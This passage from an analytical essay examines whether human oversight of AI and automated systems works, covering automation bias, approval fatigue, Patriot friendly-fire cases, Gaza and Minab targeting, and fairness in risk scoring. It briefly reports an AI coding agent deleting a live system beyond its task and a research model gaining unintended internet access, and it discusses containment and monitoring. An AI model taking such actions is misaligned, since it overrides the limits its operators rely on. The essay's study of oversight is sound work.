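*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* calculates an example in which an organisation detects 50 per cent of errors without its automated checker and 91.1 per cent with it, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the checker failed, detection would fall by 41.1 percentage points. Even the higher rate would be slightly too low for the benefits office if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, because its clerks would correct about 46 wrong decisions and spoil about 48 correct ones.

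In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast such experiments with checklists. An auditor with a checklist confirms that the overseer knows about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but all four operators in the shepherd example might pass. Experiments need staff who know how to run them, and the organisation may have to repeat them when it updates the system or changes its personnel. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. Some duties are hard to test with either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so an examiner has to choose one before counting hits.

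### What makes overseers better or worse

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One is that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask the same people to check the machine. Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Mitchell and colleagues emphasise another irony: the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when it fails. They argue that this already applies to people who supervise AI agents. The loss of practice matters more because, by the break-even rule, a more reliable system requires a more discriminating overseer.

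An overseer can help even if she is worse than the system overall, as long as she notices some of its errors without making too much else worse. Bainbridge's description of the overseer's job as "an impossible task", which Green cites, therefore seems too strong. Among Litvak's reviewers, for example, the pooled systems found 22 errors that the best one had missed. Similarly, a clerk who is worse than the software at judging most claims may still know that a local employer issues misleading payslips.

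People also become less vigilant when they watch for long periods. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, analyse this decline with signal detection theory. An operator who catches fewer errors after three hours may have become less able to see them, or she may now require more evidence before acting. Her false-alarm rate helps distinguish the two. If it has fallen along with her hit rate, she is probably requiring more evidence, and feedback on the errors she missed may help. If it has stayed the same or risen, she needs a break.

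Time pressure can undermine epistemic access and causal power, because an operator may not have time to understand what she sees or to act on it. Workload has a similar effect. AI agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, so their overseers take shortcuts. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible symptoms, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Overseers' sense of control is therefore a poor measure of their actual control.

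Training helps, but its effect is limited. Sterz and colleagues report that people who encounter a system's mistakes during training can become better at spotting them later. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Professional knowledge doesn't remove the bias either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

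The design of the screen can change an overseer's threshold without her noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares software that recommends an answer with software that gives the user hypotheses to weigh. People can be equally accurate with both but make different kinds of mistakes, because each design affects how much evidence they require. Experts were affected too. The aircraft's operator might therefore make the same number of errors with either of two screens, but kill more shepherds with one of them.

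Green cites experiments in which explaining a system's output made people trust its wrong recommendations more. He finds it more promising to have people make a preliminary judgement before they see the system's suggestion, which prevents the suggestion from directing their attention to whatever supports it. Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less.

Incentives affect an overseer's intentions. Accountability is meant to make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can backfire. If a clerk must file a report each time she overrides the software, she may let a wrong decision stand to avoid the report. An organisation could require a short explanation for a sample of all her decisions, so that accepting the software's output takes no less work than overriding it.

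In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) try to cultivate good intentions directly. They ran pilot studies at a company, with researchers and with students. Each participant wrote down the most serious risk of an AI system and one recommendation, then read both aloud while the others listened without commenting. The exercise may well make people take their role more seriously, but the pilots did not test whether participants caught more errors afterwards.

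### Proof before use

Even with good training and a good interface, an overseer will miss some errors. Green argues that policies that rely on human oversight can also do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. He therefore argues that such policies falsely reassure the public about flawed software and leave front-line staff to take the blame when it fails.

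Green's main example is a 2016 judgment by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld a man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the scores never change a sentence, they are unnecessary. If they do change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough for that purpose, which cannot be settled by giving judges discretion.

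Green proposes a two-stage procedure. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify in writing why it suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without this evidence, the agency may not use the algorithm. In the second stage, the agency must publish the justification, and it may use the algorithm only after the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

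The evidence on oversight may be more mixed than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their software's mistakes. Such variation would support his proposal to test oversight in each place it is used. A more serious problem is that a test before adoption measures people who are still alert and remember how to do the work themselves. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that their alertness and skills will decline, so the agency would have to repeat the test every year or two.

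An army could apply the first stage to the road-clearing aircraft by measuring in exercises how often operators stop strikes on shepherds and how often they stop strikes on fighters. The second stage would be harder, because an enemy might learn from the published results how to pass for a shepherd. A parliamentary committee could review the results in private instead, but this would allow less public scrutiny than Green wants.

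### Designing for distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Green that institutions have to deal with the weaknesses of individual overseers. He supports asking for evidence, but warns that it will be easier to get for safety than for fundamental rights, because people find it easier to agree that deaths are bad than to agree on what is fair. He therefore looks for arrangements that would work even if some overseers were incompetent or had bad incentives. Democracies have long guarded against the same problems in officials through elections, courts and the separation of powers.

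In Laux's account, both the overseers who can affect the original decision and those who can only correct it later may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An auditor who hopes to be hired again by the same company, for example, has a reason to be lenient. He proposes six principles, and for most of them he also describes a drawback or limit:

| Principle | What it requires | What may go wrong |
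|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that overseers can do their job | People may not agree on what a good result is |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors who rotate | New auditors lack experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people who decide together | Groups can become polarised or amplify their members' errors |
| Limited competence of institutions | Overseeing bodies that check one another | Power may pass to a less capable body |
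| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, and perhaps claims for damages | People need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Public information on how overseers work and perform | Ordinary citizens may not be able to follow it |

Laux doubts that two overseers judge much better than one, and says that the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches should require a third person if its aim is better judgement. In the benefits office example, the gain from adding overseers seems to depend on how the group decides. Suppose two clerks are each as accurate as the first one and make independent mistakes. If both must agree before they reverse a decision, their joint hit rate falls to 64 per cent and their false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, which leaves about 28 errors. If either can reverse a decision alone, about 180 remain. Three clerks who vote by majority leave about 32, slightly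 more than the pair who must agree. However, two clerks who look at the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake, and the gain will then be much smaller.

### Evaluating a forum

Courts, audit offices and parliamentary committees can also fail, and the same methods can measure how often. Such a forum's hit rate is the share of bad conduct it finds fault with, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound conduct it condemns. Counting the officers it has censured gives neither rate, just as counting a clerk's overrides does not give the clerk's.

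To test a military review board, an examiner could give it a set of strike reports, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as a confidence score averaged over three people when the rule applied to each person separately. Some files should lack evidence, such as the video from the minutes before the missile was fired, because Litvak's AI reviewers had the most trouble with omissions and an army is likely to leave out what it wants to hide.

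Such a test covers only the cases that reach the board. A board that judges every file perfectly but hears of only one bad strike in ten has an overall hit rate of 10 per cent. To estimate how many bad strikes never reach the board, inspectors would have to investigate a random sample of strikes from the complete flight records themselves.

The four conditions apply to a forum too. It needs the power to obtain documents and change what the army does, enough expertise to understand the documents, the ability to act on its own conclusions, and members who want to find the truth and do not owe their careers to the people they judge. A ministry can measure the forum's effect on later conduct by recording how many of its recommendations the army carried out, how long that took, and whether the same mistake happened again. If the ministry introduces weekly inspections in some units a year before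 the others, it can compare the two groups during that year.

Whether a strike caused "excessive" civilian harm is partly a matter of judgement, so an examiner cannot always plant a fault that every expert would recognise. She can still give the same files to two panels working independently and compare their decisions. Agreement would not prove the panels right, but if they often disagreed, the outcome for an officer would depend on which panel heard the case.

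## Whether oversight prevents unintended consequences

Taddeo and Floridi claimed that oversight makes unintended harm less likely, whereas a review board judges conduct after the event. Oversight might prevent harm in three ways: someone stops a harmful act in time, limits set beforehand rule it out, or people learn from one accident and prevent the next. Evidence that oversight works in one of these ways is weak evidence that it works in the others. Real cases are also a biased sample, because inquiries usually follow disasters and nobody investigates the strikes that an operator called off.

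### Stopping an act in time

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with it as an army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units nevertheless shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

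The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The transponder that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

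The crew thus had the power to prevent the shootdown but lacked the knowledge to use it well. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriots had only nine enemy ballistic missiles to engage during the 30 days of the war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts three out of 12, because it includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American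 F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery. Operators who distrusted every alarm would have spared the two aircraft that were shot down, but they would also have let the nine ballistic missiles through.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. According to *Machine Failing*, more experienced operators would probably not have made much difference, since they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the software. The British finding about a delay suggests that better training could at least have saved the Tornado. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because an anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar.

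Journalists report that Israeli officers also had little time to review the people whom a system called Lavender proposed as targets in Gaza. For *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly checking that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

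If this account is right, what officers checked was as much of a problem as how long they spent checking it. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman the system marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name. An officer could have spent ten minutes on that check and still approved nearly all the errors.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives to attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules. The statement about verification describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate. Settling the matter would require approval records showing how long officers spent on each target, what they looked at and how often they refused approval.

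A US strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, raised the same questions. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished American investigation, says satellite images had long shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed some of the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.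 Planners were using Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps select and rank targets. The American commander said humans kept the final authority over what to attack, and the published reports do not establish that AI chose the school by itself.

A person could therefore have taken the school off the list. But *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people would have shared the work.

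Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake rather than a result of new technology. Later reports on the investigation list over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, military staff apparently expected Maven to notice stale intelligence, but Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it.

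### Experiments with people and machines

In an experiment, unlike an inquiry, researchers can also count the cases that people got right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated national-security task. Participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

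The experiment's participants were members of the public who had no reason to fear killing anyone. It also compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than training people and observing the change. Still, it gives armed forces a reason to test whether a short course on AI makes officers more careful or merely more confident.

A broader comparison comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

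| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Tasks that involve making a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (too uncertain to rule out no effect) |
| When the AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 |
| When people alone were better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But in these experiments, adding a person did not on average improve on the AI alone, which is the comparison that matters to an organisation that already has accurate software.

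Wilson and colleagues infer from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that doesn't follow. Suppose software improves from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy, and a clerk who uses it improves from 85 to 92 per cent. Her changes used to improve the software's results and now make them worse, but she makes about half as many mistakes as before.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight because it counts all mistakes equally. By the break-even rule, an overseer who makes several minor decisions worse may still be worth having if she prevents one death. Most of these experiments tested how well people use advice, and few tested whether they can stop a rare disaster.

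The AI systems in those experiments are now old. As software outperforms people at more tasks, more decisions will be the kind where adding a person lowered accuracy. Newer work on AI agents has also found weaknesses in human checking. For example, the supervisors of a coding agent were confident but missed its less visible defects.

### Why approval requests wear people down

Many AI agents ask their user's permission before they edit a file, run a command or send a message. In principle, this lets the user veto every risky step, but according to Mitchell and colleagues, overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it.

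They explain that people handle routine decisions quickly and automatically, and that approving an agent's requests soon becomes routine because most of them are harmless. To assess a request properly, the user must remember the agent's goal, what it has already done and what it plans to do next, while also doing her own work. She rarely switches to slow, careful reasoning under these conditions. She also gets out of practice at the underlying task.

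People's approvals may also change the agent, because developers often use them to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading the details, training may reward confident summaries, which make careless approval easier. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop in a position paper. They did not run an experiment to measure how quickly users tire or how many harmful actions users approve as a result.

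They argue that people adapting to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to overseeing agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also don't expect better explanations to be enough, since a tired person would still have to read them.

Some of their remedies try to make the user think, for instance by having her review related changes together so that she can see how they fit. Others do not depend on her attention at that moment, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody approves work they benefit from. Employers could also track whether approvals get faster as the work gets harder. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data for other purposes.

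*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and 14 expert interviews. As agents prove useful, people review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. An agent's good record is therefore a risk in itself, because it gives users more reason not to check its work.

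One large workplace study seems more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise.

If reviewers had started to approve almost anything, the company might have reversed a larger share of the changes, so the result is some evidence that quality did not collapse. It does not show that human review maintained quality, because the code may have been good before anyone reviewed it. The reversal rate also excludes faults that nobody has noticed, such as undiscovered security flaws, and faults that were repaired without undoing the change. If output doubles while the rate stays the same, the number of reversed changes doubles too, which matters if each one can do damage before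 someone undoes it. To find out what the reviewers contributed, the company would have to plant faults in some of the changes and count how many the reviewers caught.

An overseer also needs to see what a system is doing. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting harder with the most advanced models.

### Limits set beforehand

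Limiting an AI system's permissions can work even when nobody is paying attention. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. An engineer watching the agent might have stopped it, but denying it permission to delete the live system would have prevented the deletion even if the engineer was inattentive.

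However, somebody has to choose the right limit. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that whoever wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Fixing either problem would have made the accident less likely without requiring anything more of the crew in the one minute they had.

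After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley describes how this failed about ten days later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18.

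The standby rule relied on the officer knowing what mode the batteries were in, and under pressure he either did not know or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force then imposed a much stricter limit, forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles during the war, but this is weak evidence that the rule worked, because no more ballistic missiles arrived either. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get authorisation to fire at such a missile, so the rule protected friendly aircraft partly by giving up the defence Patriots were there to provide.

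Limits can also permit harm. Some of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender marked. The military denied setting such categories and said it assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. If the sources are right, an officer could have enforced the limit perfectly without protecting most of those civilians.

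At Minab, some safeguards existed, but staff could ignore them. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Software that blocked a target until someone had checked a recent image would have been harder to ignore than an alert. The Pentagon had also cut back the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm. ProPublica interviewed a former senior adviser in a new civilian-protection programme, who lost his post in spring 2025 as the department dismantled the programme. The programme had been working on this type of error, though nobody can show that it would have saved the school.

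AI laboratories now combine technical limits with ways to halt their own systems. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. The company also requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

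Within 35 seconds of an order, OpenAI's central halt system can stop a training job's model from producing output. That doesn't include the time somebody needs to notice a problem and decide to give the order, and 35 seconds alone is more than half of the minute the Patriot crew had. The delay could matter a great deal if a model has got out of its enclosure, but it hardly matters if the model is slowly learning a bad habit over weeks of training. The September pause shows that the company can halt its most important work, but also that an earlier limit had failed. Outsiders have only the company's account of how well the new limits work.

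### Learning from what went wrong

Armed forces often know about a fault long before it kills someone. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's method of identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises before 2003, and said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence. After the shootdowns he gave it to the officer leading the Army's inquiry, and a technical specialist on the team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

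An earlier Patriot accident shows that writing a correction for a known error does not always prevent harm. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, the Patriot there failed to intercept it because a timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

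Inquiries can also overlook causes in a system's design. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system. *Machine Failing* argues that poor displays and other design choices contributed to the crew's mistakes. An inquiry that examines only the crew can recommend punishment or better training, but it cannot correct the displays. It may also turn the captain into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

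Sometimes an accident does lead to changes in the equipment. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. Investigators partly blamed the ship's touch-screen controls, and crews the Navy then surveyed overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles and simplify the screens. It had dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the people responsible for the software to account.

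The record on the Patriot is mixed. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he found that training was still too short and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. The same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced situations they had not rehearsed.

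Outsiders can learn only from what armed forces publish, and publication often takes a long time. The American report on the F/A-18 came out more than 20 months after the pilot's death, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Minab investigation began in March 2026, and officials told reporters it had been all but complete for months. In mid-October the Pentagon had still not released the findings, and sources said senior officials wanted to wait until after the November elections. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was still going on, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

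## Whether oversight reduces unfair impacts

Taddeo and Floridi also claimed that oversight would redress the unfair impacts of AI. But a system can harm fewer people while the remaining harm falls more heavily on one group.

### What can be unfair

A system may make mistakes about some groups more often than others. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) describes such a complaint about the COMPAS risk scores. Critics found that the scores were more likely to overstate the risk of African-American defendants and understate the risk of white defendants.

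This can happen even if a label means the same thing for everybody. Suppose that in every group, 60 per cent of people labelled "high risk" and 20 per cent of people labelled "low risk" are later arrested. In one group of 100, the software labels 50 people high risk. Of the 60 people in this group who are not later arrested, 20 were labelled high risk, an error rate of 33 per cent. In another group of 100, the software labels only 20 people high risk. Of the 72 who are not later arrested, 8 were labelled high risk, an error rate of 11 per cent. A reviewer cannot remove this gap without giving the labels a different meaning for each group, unless she has information about the individuals that the software lacks.

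People with similar cases may also be treated differently. According to *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), American law distinguishes disparate treatment (deliberately treating someone differently because of their group) from disparate impact (disproportionately harming a group, whatever the intention). Software that never receives a defendant's race can still have a disparate impact, and a judge who sees the defendant can add disparate treatment.

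Finally, leaving a harm uncorrected can be unfair. Two families may lose their benefits because of the same error, but only one may have a lawyer who gets the money back.

### Fewer errors and a wider gap

Suppose an AI system wrongly flags 20 of 100 people in one group for fraud and 10 of 100 in another. Reviewers reverse a quarter of the errors in the first group and half of those in the second:

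| | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by the AI | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Corrected by reviewers | 5 | 5 | |
| Still wrongly flagged | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The reviewers have cut the number of errors from 30 to 20, and both groups are better off. But a person in the first group used to be twice as likely as one in the second to suffer an error, and is now three times as likely. If c₁ and c₂ are the shares of errors that reviewers correct in each group, then

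new ratio = old ratio × (1 − c₁) ÷ (1 − c₂).

The ratio of errors between the two groups stays the same only if reviewers correct the same share of errors in each, and it falls only if they correct a larger share in the group that suffers more errors.

Whether the reviewers have made the system less fair depends on the measure. The difference between the groups is still ten people, but the ratio has risen. Abolishing the review would restore the lower ratio by harming ten more people, which hardly anyone would call fairer. A better remedy would be to direct more of the reviewers' effort to the first group, where there are more errors. If all ten corrections had been made there, each group would have had ten people wrongly flagged.

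An office that measures only the overall hit rate will find that its reviewers caught a third of the errors, but will miss that they caught a quarter in the first group and half in the second. It needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each group. If the reviewers wrongly flagged five more people in the first group, that group would be back at 20 errors, four times as many as the second.

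### Risk scores and bail

Reviewers may correct errors about one group less often because they share the prejudice behind those errors. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use risk scores for defendants of different races. In June 2018, 554 members of the American public each read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw a statistical model's prediction. The model used age, type of offence and criminal record, and the profiles showed these plus race and gender.

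Participants who saw the model's prediction were still less accurate than the model. When the model predicted a higher risk than they would have estimated, it influenced them 25.9 per cent more strongly if the defendant was black. They were also 36.4 per cent more likely to estimate a higher risk than the model did if the defendant was black. More confident participants tended to do worse.

These participants were not judges, and they had little chance of improving on the model because it had already used almost everything they knew. But Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges do respond to scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones.

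A Kentucky bail law provides a test of how judges override a recommendation. The state's risk score came from a 12-question checklist covering matters such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. In June 2011 the new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could disregard this if they gave a reason. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), 90 per cent of cases had low or moderate scores just before the law passed, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of them.

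In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) analysed 383,080 bail decisions that 563 judges made about male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. After the law took effect, the gap between black and white defendants widened because judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants. Differences in the defendants' risk levels did not explain this.

Some of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendation more often. That can create a disparity even if no judge treats the races differently. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 black defendants, another has 50 of each, and before the reform the judge in each county releases 30 per cent of defendants without payment. After the reform, the first judge releases 50 per cent this way and the second 35 per cent. Across the two counties, about 45 per cent of white defendants then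 go free without paying, but only about 38 per cent of black defendants do. Someone reviewing either judge's decisions would find nothing wrong, so only a body that compares courts could discover the problem.

For defendants with moderate scores, a gap remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month and controlled for charges and criminal history. Albright called this evidence suggestive. An earlier analysis of the same reform, which Green and Chen cite, found no effect on racial disparities, so the finding is uncertain.

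In a later study of Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off, probably because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. Judges had this protection for every defendant with a low or moderate score, but were free to use it for some and not for others.

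### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist an AI system that favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train AI systems to advise on hiring and lending. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version did not.

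In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, from the same two countries, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. All of them earned more if they picked an applicant who had performed well. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

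Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair version of the AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were equally likely to follow either version, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The generic version therefore turned a preference for women into a preference for men even though its influence was fairly weak.

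The professionals followed the generic AI so loosely that they probably discriminated less than it would have alone, but the experiment did not test this because the AI never decided alone. They were also asked to choose well, with pay that rewarded performance, and nobody asked them to prevent discrimination. Many real overseers are in a similar position. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

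### Screening calls about children

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more success with a faulty system. When someone reports a family to the county's hotline, staff decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has scored each case from 1 to 20 using public records. Staff investigate the highest-risk cases by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

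For a time, a technical fault sometimes showed staff the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 reports to examine whether they noticed. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. The agency then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families, which suggests that staff had noticed real problems.

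They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases the tool marked for investigation by default, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake.

This is good evidence that reviewers can catch errors, but weaker evidence about fairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not clearly widen or narrow disparities by race or income. They did not compare how often staff corrected wrong scores for black and white children, so unequal correction remains possible.

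Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with what the tool would have done alone, if it had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They published corrected results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* after the county sent them better data:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
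|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

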